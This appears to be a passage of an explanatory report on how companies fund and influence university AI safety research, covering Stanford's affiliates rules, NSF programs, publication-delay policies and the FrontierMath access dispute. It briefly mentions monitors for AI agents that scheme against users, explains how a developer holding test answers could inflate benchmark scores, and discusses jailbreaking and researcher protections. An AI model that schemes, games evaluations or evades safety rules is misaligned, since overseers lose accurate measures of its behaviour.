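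Secrecy could make recruiting harder, and there is some evidence that it did at DeepMind. DeepMind hired about 12 research and advanced-engineering staff for every departure in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 for every departure in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former staff gave other reasons, including large pay offers from competitors and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

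The same figures suggest that researchers will accept secrecy if the job is attractive enough. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Anthropic was also the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. Neither company is known for openness about its best models. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the most advanced models were the least transparent (News, *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful*, 2026, citing Axios).

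Investors don't seem to reward publication either. John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford examined 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of them had never led a paper, and that the correlation between a company's value and its number of papers was practically zero (0.017). The study, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies often announce their work. It also counted only papers on which a company researcher had a leading role, so it would have missed research that a company paid for but university professors led.

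A company that stops publishing can still use open university research. Permissive licences let it use the code without sharing anything in return, and the 2005 principles penalise companies for patent attacks but not for withholding their own research. It can also keep paying for recruiting and faculty contact, which are as valuable to a secretive company as to an open one. The universities lose more, because they still get the money but learn less about how the strongest systems work. This may make it harder for them to do research that matters to the companies building those systems.

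None of the Stanford Center's three corporate members is a leading developer of general-purpose language models. Companies like these can use a public method for checking AI without giving away their main product, much as Intel could use free software and still sell chips. The leading developers have more to lose when outsiders study their systems. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, October 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

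## Who decides how the members' money is spent?

Faculty at the Stanford Center for AI Safety decide how members' money is spent. Members can suggest topics, and a company that gives extra money can ask, but not require, that it support a particular professor. The Center still offers its highest-paying members "direct influence on research direction", and it has so few members that losing one could hurt its budget. In some other programs that companies help to fund, the companies vote on projects, while in others they have no say over which proposals win.

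### Stanford's rule

Stanford treats each affiliates program's pooled fees as unrestricted income. The faculty who manage the program may spend the money on research or administration as they see fit. One professor directs the program and answers to the university for the spending. The director must be a voting member of the Academic Senate, so neither a company employee nor a manager hired to recruit members can hold the post.

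Under Stanford University's guidelines, a company may not direct program income to a particular professor. The program itself may spend fees in one professor's laboratory, but the usual ban on work plans and deliverables still applies. Programs also shouldn't discount the fee in return for equipment or services, which could tie the research to a member's own products.

A member that wants more say can give money on top of its fee and ask the program to spend it on a research area or professor listed on the program's website. Suppose a company adds $100,000 and asks that it support a professor who studies how cars detect pedestrians. The director could give her all of it, give her half, or spend it on a colleague's research on aircraft. Whatever the director chose, the company would have no claim against the university, although it could decline to renew its membership.

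If a company and a professor both want a specific project, Stanford tells them to sign a sponsored research agreement, under which the company pays the project's full costs, including overheads. A company can therefore choose research at Stanford, but the affiliates rule stops it from using its membership fee to do so.

The same limit applies to employees whom members send to campus. These visiting scholars may do research with faculty in the program's general area, but may not carry out a project with a defined scope for their employer.

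### What a $300,000 membership offers

In its brochure for prospective members, the Stanford Center for AI Safety says that companies at its highest membership level, Strategic, work with faculty to define flagship projects that "address your organization's most pressing AI safety challenges". They also receive "Named Research/Scholar Support". The program director decides how to allocate any additional funding, according to the brochure.

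Most of this fits the university's rule if "influence" means a chance to persuade. For example, a truck maker could tell a professor that its vehicles misjudge distances in heavy rain, and the two could plan a project together if the professor found the problem interesting. The professor could also refuse, so "direct" overstates the companies' influence, but they still have a better chance than outsiders to make their case.

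The named support is harder to reconcile with the rule. It could mean a fellowship that carries the company's name, with the faculty choosing the student, which would probably be acceptable. But if a company can pick the professor its $300,000 supports, that conflicts with the ban on directing fees. Stanford lets a member request a particular professor only for money above the fee, whereas the Center lists named support as a benefit of the membership itself.

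The flagship projects also come close to work that Stanford requires a separate contract for. They could stay within the rule if the company only helped frame the question and had no right to a schedule or a finished product. The two documents are compatible on this reading, but the brochure's sales language makes the company's role sound larger than the rule allows.

In 2024, the Stanford Center for AI Safety offered companies Core membership for $300,000. Core members could help define the research agenda, sit on a Board of Advisors and "participate in the leadership of the Center". The 2026 list of benefits has no board seat, and the current price list has no Core level. The Center still calls two companies Core members, so it is unclear whether existing members lost their board seats.

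It is also unclear who exercises the director's power. The Center has three faculty co-directors and an executive director, who is the contact for companies. The brochure refers only to "the program director", and Stanford's policy requires that person to be a professor.

### How much one member matters

At the current list prices, two members at $300,000 and one at $150,000 would pay $750,000 a year. Losing one of the larger members would cut the total by 40%, to $450,000, and losing the smaller one would cut it by 20%.

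These figures are estimates based on list prices, not the Center's reported income. They use the February 2026 brochure, which lists Torc Robotics and Accenture as Core members and NRI as an Associate, and they assume that Core members pay the Strategic price. If NRI still pays the 2024 Associate price of $100,000, the total is $700,000, and losing a large member would cut it by 43%. Companies may have joined or left since February. Stanford asks each program for its total income when the program applies for renewal, but doesn't require it to publish the figure.

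The program also has less than the full $750,000 to spend, because the university takes an infrastructure charge from membership fees. But the Center has received money from federal agencies, charities and other companies, so 40% of the fees would be a smaller share of its total budget.

A member that pays two-fifths of the fees can influence decisions even if it has no formal right to make them. Suppose the director can support one more doctoral student and has two good proposals, one on how self-driving trucks recognise obstacles and one on whether chatbots give harmful advice to people in distress. Torc develops self-driving trucks, so the director could guess which project it would prefer. If Torc's membership were due for renewal soon, the director might choose the truck project even if nobody at Torc had mentioned it.

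Annual membership renewals add to the pressure, because a doctoral student usually needs several years of support and could lose funding halfway through a thesis if a company left. The Center asks companies for a three-year commitment "to ensure continuity of funding", but the request doesn't appear to bind them.

There is no public evidence that the Center has chosen projects in this way. Several of its research areas, such as surgical robots and mental health, have no obvious connection to its three members. The risk would also shrink if the Center grew, because with ten members paying $300,000 each, one departure would cost it a tenth of its fees.

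### Research centres where members vote

The US National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds university research, gives companies a formal vote in its Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers. Companies, nonprofits and government agencies pay annual fees to join a centre, and each appoints one representative to the centre's Industry Advisory Board. The board meets twice a year to review progress and select new projects. About 90% of the industry money is meant for research.

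According to NSF's *Joining a Center*, the board "ranks and selects" the projects. A full member has one vote, and members that pay a reduced fee typically get a fraction of one. A company can buy several memberships but can't have more than two votes. If one of a centre's eight full members bought two memberships, it would have two of the nine votes. The cap may be weaker for large corporate groups, because two divisions of the same parent count as separate members if each has its own tax number.

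NSF's *Membership Agreement*, the standard contract that every member signs, describes a weaker board that "primarily makes recommendations" on projects, so the universities formally seem to keep the final decision. A university that often overruled its board would risk losing the members' fees, so universities probably follow most recommendations. Members also have a say over procedure, since both a centre's academic leaders and its board must approve its bylaws.

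Members of these centres may read any paper before publication and ask for a delay. Each centre sets the maximum delay in its contract. NSF (2020) gave 90 days as typical in a presentation for one centre's board. The universities own the patents, but members who pay the patent costs can use them royalty-free.

A centre can choose more open terms. In one version of the contract, all software comes out under the permissive Apache licence, and the parties agree not to patent it. In another, all work funded by membership fees enters the public domain once it is complete and members have reviewed the publication. Members keep their early access and their vote in both versions, so a centre could release all its software publicly while companies still chose its projects.

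### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

Amazon agreed in 2019 to share the cost of an NSF grant program on fairness in AI, which covered subjects such as bias, transparency and accountability. University researchers proposed the projects, and NSF chose among them through its usual peer review, in which other scientists judge each proposal. In a later call for proposals, NSF (2021) repeated that Amazon would "not play a role in the selection of proposals for award". Amazon's employees couldn't take part in a proposal on the company's behalf, though a professor who also consulted for Amazon could take part in their university role only.

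The program had funded 21 projects after two years, according to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*. NSF expected them to produce open-source tools, public datasets and widely accessible publications. Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the grantee asked or agreed, and NSF told grantees not to give the company any information they didn't intend to share widely.

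Amazon could still affect the program at other stages. It was NSF's partner in the call for proposals, which set the subject and said the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". A researcher who thought some systems should never be sold might have hesitated to apply, although the call also invited research on detecting bias and the theoretical limits of fairness. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported that Amazon could review a project's budget and negotiate terms before committing its share. That could have let Amazon refuse to fund a project NSF had selected, leaving NSF to find the rest of the money or cut the grant.

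Critics objected to the partnership itself. Nicholas Weber, who studies research funding at the University of Washington, told Government Technology that corporate co-sponsors were "more or less piggybacking" on NSF's peer review. The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler argued that organisations working to make AI fair must have public funding, and that society shouldn't rely on industry to fill the gap. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reported his argument and NSF's reply, which cited the selection rule and the open results. NSF addressed favouritism and secrecy but didn't really answer Benkler, who objected to companies paying for research on how society should judge their products, even if someone else chose the grant recipients fairly.

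Amazon's contribution is also hard to trace because the budget listed for each award on NSF's website includes only the federal money.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several charitable donors, who together committed more than $10 million. The four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI systems. They initially put an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, in charge of the money. The Forum said in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* that a committee of independent experts, AI company experts and people with grant-making experience would advise Meridian.

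That separation ended in 2025. Meridian announced in June that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. An organisation founded by the companies now distributes money for research that includes independent tests of those companies' models. The change gave the companies more control, but it isn't evidence that they wanted it, because Meridian's closure prompted the change.

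In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum named 11 grantees, which had received more than $5 million in total. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a "rigorous review process" for more than 100 proposals, but does not identify the reviewers or state whether company staff scored the applications. Four of the grantees were universities. Most of the others were research organisations outside the large AI companies, including Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users.

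The fund called for these proposals in late 2024, when Meridian was still in charge, so these grants are a poor guide to what the Forum will choose by itself. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that deal with urgent bottlenecks, which gives whoever defines the bottlenecks considerable power over the agenda. When the Forum made the first grants in 2024, it said the results should be publicly available.

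### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, runs a larger fund called the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems act as people intend. Its money comes from governments, charities and companies. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total, or about 21%. Under the list-price assumptions, one large member of the Stanford Center would pay roughly twice that share of the center's fees.

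Researchers anywhere in the world could propose projects. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications in the first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Each shortlisted team worked with one of the institute's researchers to improve its plan. To avoid favouritism, that researcher did not sit on the panel that assessed the team's full proposal.

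Companies could influence the decision at this stage. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before a selection board made the final decision. Anthropic could therefore have scored a proposal to look for dangerous behaviour in its own models. The guidance doesn't explain what would happen if the independent panel ranked such a proposal highly and a company gave it a low score, or whether a company could withhold its own money from a project that the board approved.

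Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on the project's expert advisory board, also sits on OpenAI's board. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted this at the launch, before OpenAI became a funder. The institute doesn't list the advisory board among the bodies that select projects, so this connection matters less than the funders' right to score applications.

Grantees of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project have less freedom than Stanford professors who spend pooled fees. They agree to a plan with deliverables, and the project normally pays them each month after they report on their milestones. They own their inventions, but must give the project a licence to use them and to let others use them. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) accepts papers and code as deliverables and requires a final report from every team. It doesn't require teams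 to publish, though the funding agreement that successful applicants sign might. The institute has since closed applications and doesn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

The table compares who has a say at each stage.

| Program | Who proposes projects | Who chooses | What one company can block | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford affiliates programs | Faculty; members may suggest topics | Faculty; the director allocates extra money | Nothing, though it can leave | Members and the public get the same results |
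| NSF research centres | Researchers, with members' input | Member board, formally by recommendation | Nothing alone; it has at most two votes | Members review papers first and can request a delay |
| NSF and Amazon | University and nonprofit researchers | NSF, after peer review | Possibly its own share of a grant | Open tools, data and papers expected |
| AI Safety Fund | Researchers who answer a call | Meridian at first; the Forum since 2025 | Not public | Results meant to be public |
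| Alignment Project | Researchers who answer a call | Selection board, after expert review and funders' scores | Not stated | No duty to publish in the guidance for applicants |

### Novartis at Berkeley

Arguments over company seats on university committees are older than AI safety research. In 1998 the Department of Plant and Microbial Biology at the University of California, Berkeley, signed a five-year agreement with Novartis, a Swiss company that then sold drugs and agricultural products. Novartis agreed to pay $25 million in return for the first right to negotiate licences for about a third of the department's discoveries, including some the government paid for.

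A five-person research committee divided the money among the professors, and Novartis filled two of the seats. The three professors on the committee could outvote the company only if they all agreed, since Novartis needed just one of them to win a vote. The agreement also covered most of the department's faculty, so a professor who wanted nothing to do with Novartis still worked in a department that depended on its money.

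The dispute on campus led Berkeley's faculty senate to request an outside review. A team from Michigan State University led by the sociologist Lawrence Busch published its findings in 2004, after the agreement had ended. It found little evidence that Novartis had redirected the department's research, and concluded that neither the large benefits nor the serious harms people had predicted had occurred. The team still advised Berkeley to avoid agreements with whole departments.

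This is some evidence that a company can hold committee seats without taking over the research, but it is limited because nobody knows which projects the professors would have pursued without the money. The original sponsor also had little time to use whatever influence it had, because Novartis's agricultural business became part of a new company, Syngenta, in 2000.

### The oil companies' agreements

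In *Big Oil Goes to College* (2010), Jennifer Washburn, a journalist who writes about corporate money in universities, examined ten agreements between energy companies and American universities. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, published the report. The agreements were worth a total of $833 million over ten years. Academics lacked a majority on the main governing body in nine of them, and companies fully controlled that body in four of the nine.

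The companies had just as much power over individual projects. Eight agreements let the sponsors control both the evaluation and the selection of research proposals, and none required independent peer review. On paper, these companies had far more power than Novartis had at Berkeley, where academics held three of the five committee seats.

Washburn examined contracts, so her figures show what the companies were allowed to do. The contracts wouldn't show whether a sponsor with full control simply approved whatever the professors suggested, or whether a professor avoided some subjects from the start because she knew an oil company would judge her proposal.

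One of the ten agreements funded Stanford's Global Climate and Energy Project, whose sponsors included ExxonMobil. It was separate from the affiliates programs, so their rule on faculty control didn't apply.

### The case for academic control and the case for a company vote

The American Association of University Professors recommends that academics hold the majority on any body that governs a large research alliance with companies, and that they control project selection. Its *Recommended Principles to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships* (2014) also calls for peer review of proposals by experts with no stake in the alliance. Sponsors could still advise on topics. The association wrote these principles for alliances much larger than the Stanford Center's membership program, but they can apply to smaller ones too.

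Stanford's affiliates rule passes the test of academic control because companies have no votes. But it doesn't require peer review, so a director can give the pooled money to close colleagues, or to a project that a large member has praised, without asking an outside expert whether it is the best use of the funds. The NSF program with Amazon used peer review, so a proposal that Amazon disliked could win funding on its merits. The NSF centres fail the test of academic control if the board's recommendations usually decide the outcome, because companies and other members make up the board.

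Companies have a reasonable case for a vote. NSF gives members a vote so that university teams do research "of high relevance to the industrial members", and engineers who run a system every day may know about failures that academics have never seen. Companies choose or nominate subjects in other partnerships too. Facebook's scientific committee identified joint projects at Berkeley, and drug companies nominate proteins for the Structural Genomics Consortium to study. A company that had no say in the subject might prefer to spend the money on its own staff.

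A vote can also be fairer than informal influence. Members of an NSF centre vote under written rules with a cap, so they know how much power each has. A Stanford member that pays 40% of the fees has no vote, but it can talk to the faculty privately, and neither the other members nor the public will know what it asked for.

Relevance is a weaker argument for letting companies choose the projects in safety research than in most engineering. A group of car makers that votes for work on better batteries will probably benefit from whatever the researchers find. If the same companies vote on which driving systems to test for dangerous faults, some of them stand to lose from a good study. They may prefer useful research on faults that every manufacturer shares to research that would show whose cars are worst. A director who depends on their fees could make the same choice, but with an academic majority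 and outside reviewers, someone without a product at stake could at least object.

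## What may a sponsor delay, review or keep back?

A company that pays for a defined project at Stanford may read the paper before publication and delay it for up to 90 days. It may not veto the paper or keep its name secret. Federal auditors who surveyed large American research universities in 2003 found that most set similar limits. These limits cover the contracts universities sign, but companies also control many of the models, data and tests that AI safety researchers need.

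### What Stanford counts as secret research

Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), a faculty senate policy last revised in 2016, bans research programs that require secrecy. The ban applies if any part of the documents that set up the funding isn't "freely publishable", or if the sponsor is likely to delay the project's papers for longer than it needs to check them for its own confidential information, which Stanford puts at 90 days. It also applies if the research depends on confidential data so central that a colleague without access couldn't participate fully. Stanford uses this last test for its affiliates programs too.

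Under the rule on funding documents, Stanford must be free to publish its contracts but doesn't have to, so it can keep its template membership agreements behind a login. The policy also says that all interested people should have access to the data behind a study, but it bans only secrecy that a project requires, so a group doesn't break the ban by neglecting to post its data.

Stanford also refuses contracts that stop it from disclosing the contract's existence, the general subject of the research, the sponsor's identity or the results. But donors may stay anonymous if they don't ask for a specified line of research, and individuals or non-governmental funders may if they have a good reason to protect someone's privacy. A company could therefore give money anonymously to a Stanford laboratory if it didn't ask for particular research, but it couldn't join an affiliates program anonymously,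 because each program must list its members.

Other rules give researchers a personal reason to avoid secret work. Under them, students shouldn't start a thesis that has a substantial chance of becoming secret, and a secret thesis can't earn a degree. Work that the university's full Advisory Board can't examine shouldn't count towards an appointment or promotion.

### How long a paper can wait

A contract for sponsored research at Stanford may give the company up to 90 days to file a patent or to read and comment on a manuscript. The university can agree to this only if, when the project begins, it has no reason to expect the sponsor to suppress the paper or impose substantive changes. The researchers can ignore the company's comments. The 90-day limit is half as long as Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on its own "strategic" papers.

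Stanford also has rules for confidential information that a company supplies. Suppose a robot maker gives a professor its private accident records, and she writes a paper on why the robots hit people. The company may check the draft for anything it gave her in confidence, but it must do so quickly and identify the sentences it thinks reveal the information. It can't object to the paper on the grounds that her conclusions would hurt sales.

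Publication of clinical research done at several sites can be delayed much longer, up to 24 months after the last site finishes. In these studies, a committee collects the data from all the hospitals and decides on joint publication. The Stanford researcher must be free to publish without restriction after the 24 months, but one slow hospital could postpone the start of that period for everyone.

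The Dean of Research may approve a longer delay for other projects when it is "in the best interests of the research". The policy sets no maximum, but the contract must guarantee that the researcher can publish within a defined period. Professors may not put students on a project if an extended delay could hold up a thesis. This probably makes the exception hard to use in AI laboratories, where doctoral students do much of the work.

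Stanford University's *Openness in Research Checklist*, a form for reviewing agreements, is stricter than the policy on sponsor review. The policy allows sponsors to review and comment on manuscripts in general, while the checklist flags any right of review that goes beyond patents and the sponsor's proprietary information. A flagged contract goes to a senior research official, who could still approve it. The checklist is probably stricter because of export law, discussed below.

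### Limits at other universities

The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* gives sponsors 60 days to comment on a paper and check it for their data, or 90 days in total if the university and sponsor also need to screen it for intellectual property. The lead researcher and the research office must both agree to any longer delay for patents or similar protection, and the delay must be unlikely to hold up any student's graduation. Sponsors may not forbid researchers to name them in publications.

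Arizona State University allows less time for ordinary review. Under its *RSP 406* (2004, revised March 2025), sponsors get 30 days, or 90 in total if someone may apply for a patent. The sponsor identifies its confidential information and the university removes it. A researcher who wants to accept tighter restrictions has to seek a waiver.

The University of California sets no single number of days that a sponsor may delay publication. *Chapter 1* of its contracts and grants manual normally rules out contracts that would let the sponsor own the results, make the final decision on publication or delay it for an unreasonable time. Campuses can be more specific, and UC Davis' *Research Agreements* allows 30 to 60 days for removing confidential information or protecting a patent.

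| University | Ordinary review | Review with a patent filing | Longer or other restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | 24 months for multi-site clinical research; otherwise the Dean decides |
| Oregon | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days in total | Longer patent delays under conditions; listed exceptions, including standardised tests |
| Arizona State | Up to 30 days | Up to 90 days in total | By waiver |
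| University of California | No system-wide number; 30 to 60 days at Davis | The same | By exception, for instance if the sponsor is buying a book or film |

The exceptions matter more to AI research than the small differences in the number of days allowed. Oregon has a streamlined process for approving restrictions on contributions to standardised tests, because an exam is useless once its contents are public. The University of California may accept limits on publication if a sponsor is clearly buying a product, such as a manual or a film. A company that commissioned a test for AI models might try to use either exception, though neither university mentions such tests.

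These rules work only if someone applies them to the contract. One University of California campus accepted a restrictive clause, which the US Department of the Interior used to block the release of a study. In 1970 the university's president then reminded its campuses of the policy. Decades later, the university's lawyers advised researcher Betty Dong not to contest a contract that let a company suppress her paper, as the California Legislature's *State Resolution 66* records.

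### Why a publication veto can trigger export controls

American export law restricts sharing some technology with other countries, and with foreign nationals inside the United States. Universities avoid most of these restrictions through an exemption for fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. *"Technology" or "Software" That Arises During, or Results From, Fundamental Research* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts technology and software that come out of such research, as long as the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so.

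A company may still review the paper without ending the exemption, but only to check that it doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information the company supplied or that publishing it wouldn't compromise patent rights. The patent check may cause no more than a temporary delay. If the company can also use the review to decide whether to withhold the results, the project loses its exempt status, as the University of California's staff guidance, *Identify and Safeguard Controlled Information*, explains. An open-ended wait can also end the exemption. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* treats a general requirement to withhold a paper "pending review" as such a restriction.

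Suppose a company pays a university group to write software for controlling drones and keeps a veto over publication. If the software falls within the export rules, the university may need a government licence before a foreign doctoral student can work on it. If the company gives up its veto after two years, the software can qualify for the exemption again, but by then the student may have had to leave the project. The veto would matter much less to the university if the software did not need a licence anyway.

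The exemption also doesn't cover controlled technology that a company lends to the researchers. If the drone maker supplied its own restricted software, that software would stay under the export rules even if the group could publish all its findings.

Arizona State warns its researchers that losing the exemption would create substantial administrative work and could bring substantial penalties. A university negotiator can therefore refuse a sponsor's veto on legal grounds as well as on principle. The University of California forbids employees to agree to informal publication limits, written or spoken, so a professor may not sign an open contract and then privately promise the sponsor to keep a result quiet.

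### What universities reported in 2003

In the first half of 2003, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed the 200 universities that received the most federal research money and got usable answers from 171 (*Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education*). GAO's *University Research* (2003) reports that 160 of them let sponsors review a manuscript before publication, typically for 30 to 90 days. Ten allowed up to 120 or 180 days, and one allowed 365. The California Institute of Technology, Howard University and Iowa State University allowed no delays.

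GAO's *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education* gives detailed answers from those 160 universities. Of these, 94.4% let a sponsor delay a paper to check for proprietary information, and 91.9% allow a delay to check for intellectual property. Only 14 universities (8.8%) knew of a sponsor that had delayed publication beyond the university's limits in the previous three years, not counting classified or sensitive research. Another 5% were uncertain.

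The 8.8% is a share of universities, not papers, so a university that knew of one late paper among thousands counted the same as one that knew of 20. The figure also includes delays by government sponsors, so the share with an overdue company review could be lower.

The true number of delays could also be much higher. Several administrators told GAO that a sponsor and a research team could agree on a delay without informing the university. A survey of administrators would miss such agreements, which the University of California now forbids. Surveys of researchers, covered in the next section, are more likely to find them.

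Besides the cases involving companies, thirteen universities knew of a federal sponsor that had blocked, or tried to block, publication of sensitive but unclassified research in the same three years.

### When a company owns the data or the test

Publication rules can stop a study before it begins. In *Data use agreements, and university research policies regarding restrictions on publication* (2021), a Stanford academic describes turning down data from outside organisations more than once because their terms conflicted with the university's rules. The post quotes a 2020 article in *Science* by Michelle Mello and colleagues, who found that negotiators argued about publication rights less often than about privacy or liability, but that disputes over publication were serious when they arose. They advised universities to stay firm on publication. When a university refuses data for this reason,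 the public loses the study that the data would have made possible, but the company can't supply data to many researchers and allow only the flattering papers to appear.

These rules are harder to apply to tests for AI models, because researchers have to keep a held-out test set, or at least its answers, from developers.

A developer with the answers can inflate a score even without training on them. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each of which can solve a quarter of all problems of a certain kind. It runs them all on the same 250 problems and picks the one with the highest score. If luck affected each version independently, that version would score about 29%, although it was no better than the others. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. But a company that can run the test every day can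 also use the scores to choose which training methods to keep, and the model will gradually come to fit the test.

An outside group can prevent this by keeping the answers and running the tests itself. The questions are harder to protect, because the group has to send them to the company to test a model that runs on the company's computers. The company could in principle record the questions and pay experts to solve them.

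### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, used a company's money to build a test of this kind called FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. It measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but a group that built a safety test for a company would face the same questions about ownership and access.

OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50 that Epoch would hold back. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement.

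Epoch asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024 but didn't receive it until shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December, so the public first learned about the benchmark without knowing who had paid for it. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had scored less than 2% (Meyer, 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*, Fortune). Epoch then named OpenAI as a supporter but didn't explain who owned the problems or could see them.

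The arrangement became a public dispute in January 2025, when an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. The contractor wrote that most of them believed only Epoch would use their work. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements, but that these covered only the problems.

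Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, apologised in a reply and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding or OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch's formal statement describes a narrower restriction, under which Epoch could tell the mathematicians that "an AI company" had sponsored the work and needed permission only to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. Both accounts can be true if Epoch was free to mention a company but not to name it. In that case, the contract explains why the mathematicians didn't hear OpenAI's name, but not why many of them didn't know that any AI company was involved. Epoch concedes in the statement that it should have told them more systematically.

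The two accounts also differ on the held-out problems. Besiroglu wrote that a set unseen by OpenAI "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", which sounds as if the set already existed. According to the formal statement, Epoch was still "finalizing" it. So when OpenAI announced o3's score, nobody had checked it on problems whose solutions the company didn't have.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3 and had no answer when the article appeared, though an OpenAI employee denied elsewhere that the company had used the data to guide the model's development. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch. The missing disclosure kept readers from asking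 who had access to the answers, though it isn't evidence that the score was false.

Fifty held-out problems allow only a rough check. If a model could solve a quarter of such problems, chance alone would put its score on 50 of them more than six percentage points above or below 25% about a third of the time. The check would probably catch a model that had memorised most of the other answers, but it might miss a gain of five or ten points from OpenAI's access.

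Epoch AI promised that in future it would disclose from the start who sponsors its work and who has access to the data. By June 2026 its FrontierMath benchmark had 338 problems, and Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. That month, Epoch dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. It has published only 12 problems, so outsiders could have found very few of the errors themselves.

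### Would Stanford have signed the FrontierMath contract?

Stanford would have had to refuse the clause that kept OpenAI's name secret. With two exceptions, the university rejects contracts that stop it from naming the sponsor. Neither exception would apply, because OpenAI was paying for specified work and wasn't protecting anyone's privacy. OpenAI's later permission wouldn't have helped, because Stanford has to be free to name the sponsor from the start. Oregon would have had a similar objection, since it doesn't let sponsors stop researchers from naming them in a paper.

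The clause that let Epoch test any model and publish the scores would have been acceptable. OpenAI couldn't stop Epoch from reporting that a competitor's model had done better than its own.

OpenAI's control of the problems is harder to judge because it depends on whether the problems count as research results. If they do, Stanford couldn't have accepted a rule that nobody else could see them without OpenAI's written permission. The rule had no end date, so it would have exceeded the 90-day limit. The Dean could have approved a longer delay only if the contract had specified when the researchers could publish. Stanford's protection for confidential information wouldn't have applied either, because it covers information that an outsider gives to the researchers, and the mathematicians had written these problems for Epoch.

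OpenAI has a better case if the problems count as a product and the scores as the results. The University of California might have treated the problems like a film that a sponsor was buying, and Oregon might have treated them as a standardised test. But Oregon would first have required every participant at the university to accept the publication limits in writing. The University of California's *Principles Regarding Future Research Results* (1999) gives everyone involved in a project the right to understand who will have which rights in the results. Under either rule, the mathematicians should have learned much more before they started.

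Stanford's openness policy doesn't forbid a sponsor from getting privileged access to a test or using the answers in training. It limits a company's power to stop researchers from publishing, but doesn't restrict how the company uses the work it receives. The rules for affiliates programs would have prevented the special access, because they require members and non-members to get the same results. But if Epoch had given everyone the solutions, every developer could have trained on them. For a test to be fair, the answers must stay secret from all developers, including the one that pays for it, and a university would have to write that into the contract itself.

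### Permission to test a company's model

Many researchers who test AI models have no contract with the developer. They open an ordinary account and accept the company's terms of service, which a university's contracts office may never see. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) examined the terms and practices of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and found that none fully protected independent safety research. The models studied included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were already old when the brief appeared, so some of the terms may have changed by 2026.

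The companies' terms generally banned jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its safety rules. A researcher testing whether a model will help someone attack a computer network may have to jailbreak it, and the company could then suspend her account or, in principle, sue her. Klyman and colleagues argue that the risk of suspension alone discourages researchers from studying some subjects.

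Some companies ran special access programs for researchers but generally chose the participants themselves, so a critic could have trouble getting in. OpenAI, Google and Meta also paid people who reported security flaws and gave them some legal protection. These offers mostly covered traditional problems, such as breaking into another user's account, not a model's dangerous answers. Meta kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

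Three companies went further. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if researchers disclosed the flaws appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise. After seeing an early draft of the research behind the brief, OpenAI extended its protection to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic work on model safety. Anthropic began paying for new jailbreaks that worked across many requests in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. These changes suggest that public criticism can improve access, but each company still decided what to protect.

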